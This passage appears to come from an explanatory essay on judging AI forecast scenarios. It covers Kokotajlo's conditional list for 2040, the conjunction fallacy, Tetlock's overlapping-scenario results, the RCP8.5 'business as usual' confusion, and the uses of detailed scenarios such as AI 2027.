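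The most important objection was that Kokotajlo had kept his expectations about AI and only removed AGI from the end. The critic argued that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2040, something has probably gone wrong with the methods that were supposed to lead to it, so a world without AGI would have had another slump in AI. People would use chatbots about as much as in 2021, driverless cars would still be expected soon, and companies would have stopped spending heavily on large models. Kokotajlo answered that he had included only the AI developments that seemed certain to happen anyway.

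The critic was right about the logic. If *X* is an item on the list and *A* is strong AI by 2040, with probability *p*, then

$P(X \mid \text{not } A) = \dfrac{P(X) - p \, P(X \mid A)}{1-p}$

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 70% chance that most new cars will drive themselves in 2040, and a 90% chance if strong AI exists. If the probability of strong AI, *p*, is 45%, the chance without strong AI is 54%. She has to make this adjustment for every item that strong AI would affect, because her overall forecasts don't apply to a scenario without it.

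But the critic's predictions about a world without AGI have done badly. Chatbots have spread, companies have spent more than ever on large models, and driverless taxis are carrying passengers. Anyone who believed these things wouldn't happen without AGI should now think AGI more likely. The critic agreed in advance to make that update for driverless cars, but not for expensive models, because spending shows how close people think AGI is, and they can be wrong. Alternatively, the critic may have misjudged how useful AI could become without being AGI. The systems of 2026 are evidence for that too, since hundreds of millions of people use them even though they fail at most freelance projects.

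About a year and a half after making the list, Kokotajlo wrote that its premise looked more and more unlikely. He thought the items were holding up fairly well but found them hard to judge, because they applied only to a future he no longer expected. A list like this can't be fully graded unless its premise comes true. It would be unfair to cite it as his forecast for AI in 2040 or to mark it wrong if strong AI arrives in 2032.

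A planner can still use it for her own branch without strong AI if she updates the starting point. That branch has to include at least the AI of 2026, unless she has a reason to think people will stop using it.

### Why a good story seems likely

A detailed scenario can raise a reader's estimate of the probability of strong AI without giving her any new evidence. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed why in a 1983 paper. At a conference in July 1982, they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland that year and that it and the United States would then suspend relations.

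The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first and requires something else as well:

$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$

But the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, so the two together made a better story. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

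Each event added to a scenario can make it seem more probable, even though it gives the scenario another way to fail. Someone who finds "superintelligence by 2030" far-fetched may find it believable that China steals a model, the United States speeds up in response, and superintelligence follows by 2030. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps have the opposite problem, because attaching a number to each step made the total very small.

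Having several scenarios doesn't solve the problem. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock asked experts about the futures of Canada and Japan and had them work through detailed accounts of how various outcomes might come about. The experts raised their probabilities for one outcome after another, until the total for mutually exclusive outcomes was well over 100%. The effect was strongest among experts who were open to many points of view, and who were usually the better forecasters, because they could imagine a convincing route to almost any outcome.

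A planner who reads *AI 2027* and then *Slow Burn* could end up giving 40% to a rapid take-off, 50% to steady progress and 45% to a slowdown, for a total of 135%. Dividing each by 1.35 gives 30%, 37% and 33%, which add up to 100%, but it would be better to write down her probabilities before reading and to keep some for futures that nobody has described. She should also check that the scenarios exclude each other. The British ones don't, since the office says that the real future could move from one to another.

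Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that the team wrote a second ending for *AI 2027* partly so that readers wouldn't think the team was too confident in the first. This probably worked for some readers, but Tetlock's results suggest that others found both endings more likely than they had before reading them.

People can also come to treat an extreme scenario as the expected one because they see it so often. Thousands of climate studies have used RCP8.5, a scenario named for its 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating in 2100. Its developers assumed a large population, slow technical progress and no new climate policy, and chose it to represent the high end of published scenarios. Many later papers and news reports called it "business as usual", as though the world were heading there unless something changed.

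Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in *Nature* in 2020. They pointed out that RCP8.5 requires coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century and leads to nearly 5°C of warming, whereas policies at the time implied about 3°C. Other researchers defended it the same year, because total emissions since 2005 had closely followed it and because planners need to know about bad outcomes. A study of the worst floods a city might face can reasonably use RCP8.5, but readers would be wrong to treat the result as the flood to expect.

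Part of the confusion came from the word "baseline", which climate modellers use for a case without new climate policy. AI scenarios can cause similar confusion, whether or not they assume strong AI. A scenario with fast AI progress could become the standard assumption in employment studies because it is widely read, while a "no strong AI" scenario could still be called "business as usual" long after most forecasters had stopped expecting it.

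### What the detail is good for

Detailed scenarios are still useful for testing policies. A policy that sounds sensible in a paragraph may prove implausible when somebody tries to describe, month by month, how it succeeds. The AI Futures Project calls this "scenario scrutiny" and found it difficult itself. While writing *AI 2027*, the group tried for some time to produce a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months, but couldn't write one with believable geopolitics. *AI 2040* is its later attempt, which depends on a treaty between the United States and China. Readers who think the treaty is unrealistic have learned something about how hard the problem is, even if they give the whole scenario a probability close to zero.

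Vague forecasts are also hard to grade. "AI will advance rapidly" would have been true in 2025 whatever the score on SWE-bench. Because *AI 2027* gave numbers and dates, its authors could measure how far real progress had fallen behind the scenario and adjust their later dates. It also prompted others to make specific predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), for example, predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI still won't be meaningfully self-improving. METR's findings at Anthropic have already made the second prediction look doubtful, though people will disagree about what "meaningfully" means.

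Leaving out everything improbable would make a scenario less realistic, too. Lifland gives the example of some extraordinary event that has a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the likeliest option will leave it out every time. Over three years, however, the chance that no such event occurs is

$0.97^{36} \approx 33\%$

so the completely quiet story is wrong two times in three. Some surprise is likely, although any particular surprise isn't. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* should probably have included more of them, even at the cost of giving critics an easy target.

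There is some evidence that a careful writer can get a lot right this way. A few months after his list for 2040, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story with no condition attached. He and his co-authors say it anticipated models that reason step by step, limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists some errors. The export limits came in 2022, not 2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than predicted, and the expected wave of AI propaganda did not appear. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, and the success of one scenario out of many could be partly luck. But its record is better than that of most of the expert panels for the same period.

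Most detailed stories about the 2030s are by people who expect strong AI soon. Plateau and Slow Burn end in 2029 and 2030, and Kokotajlo's list for 2040 has no plot. The planner's branch without strong AI will therefore seem less detailed than the other, and may seem less likely just because of that. She can correct for this by writing it at the same length, with named employers, dated events and figures for each year. She would have to explain, for instance, what developers do with their data centres after 2033 if the models stop improving, and why none of the other methods has worked by 2040.
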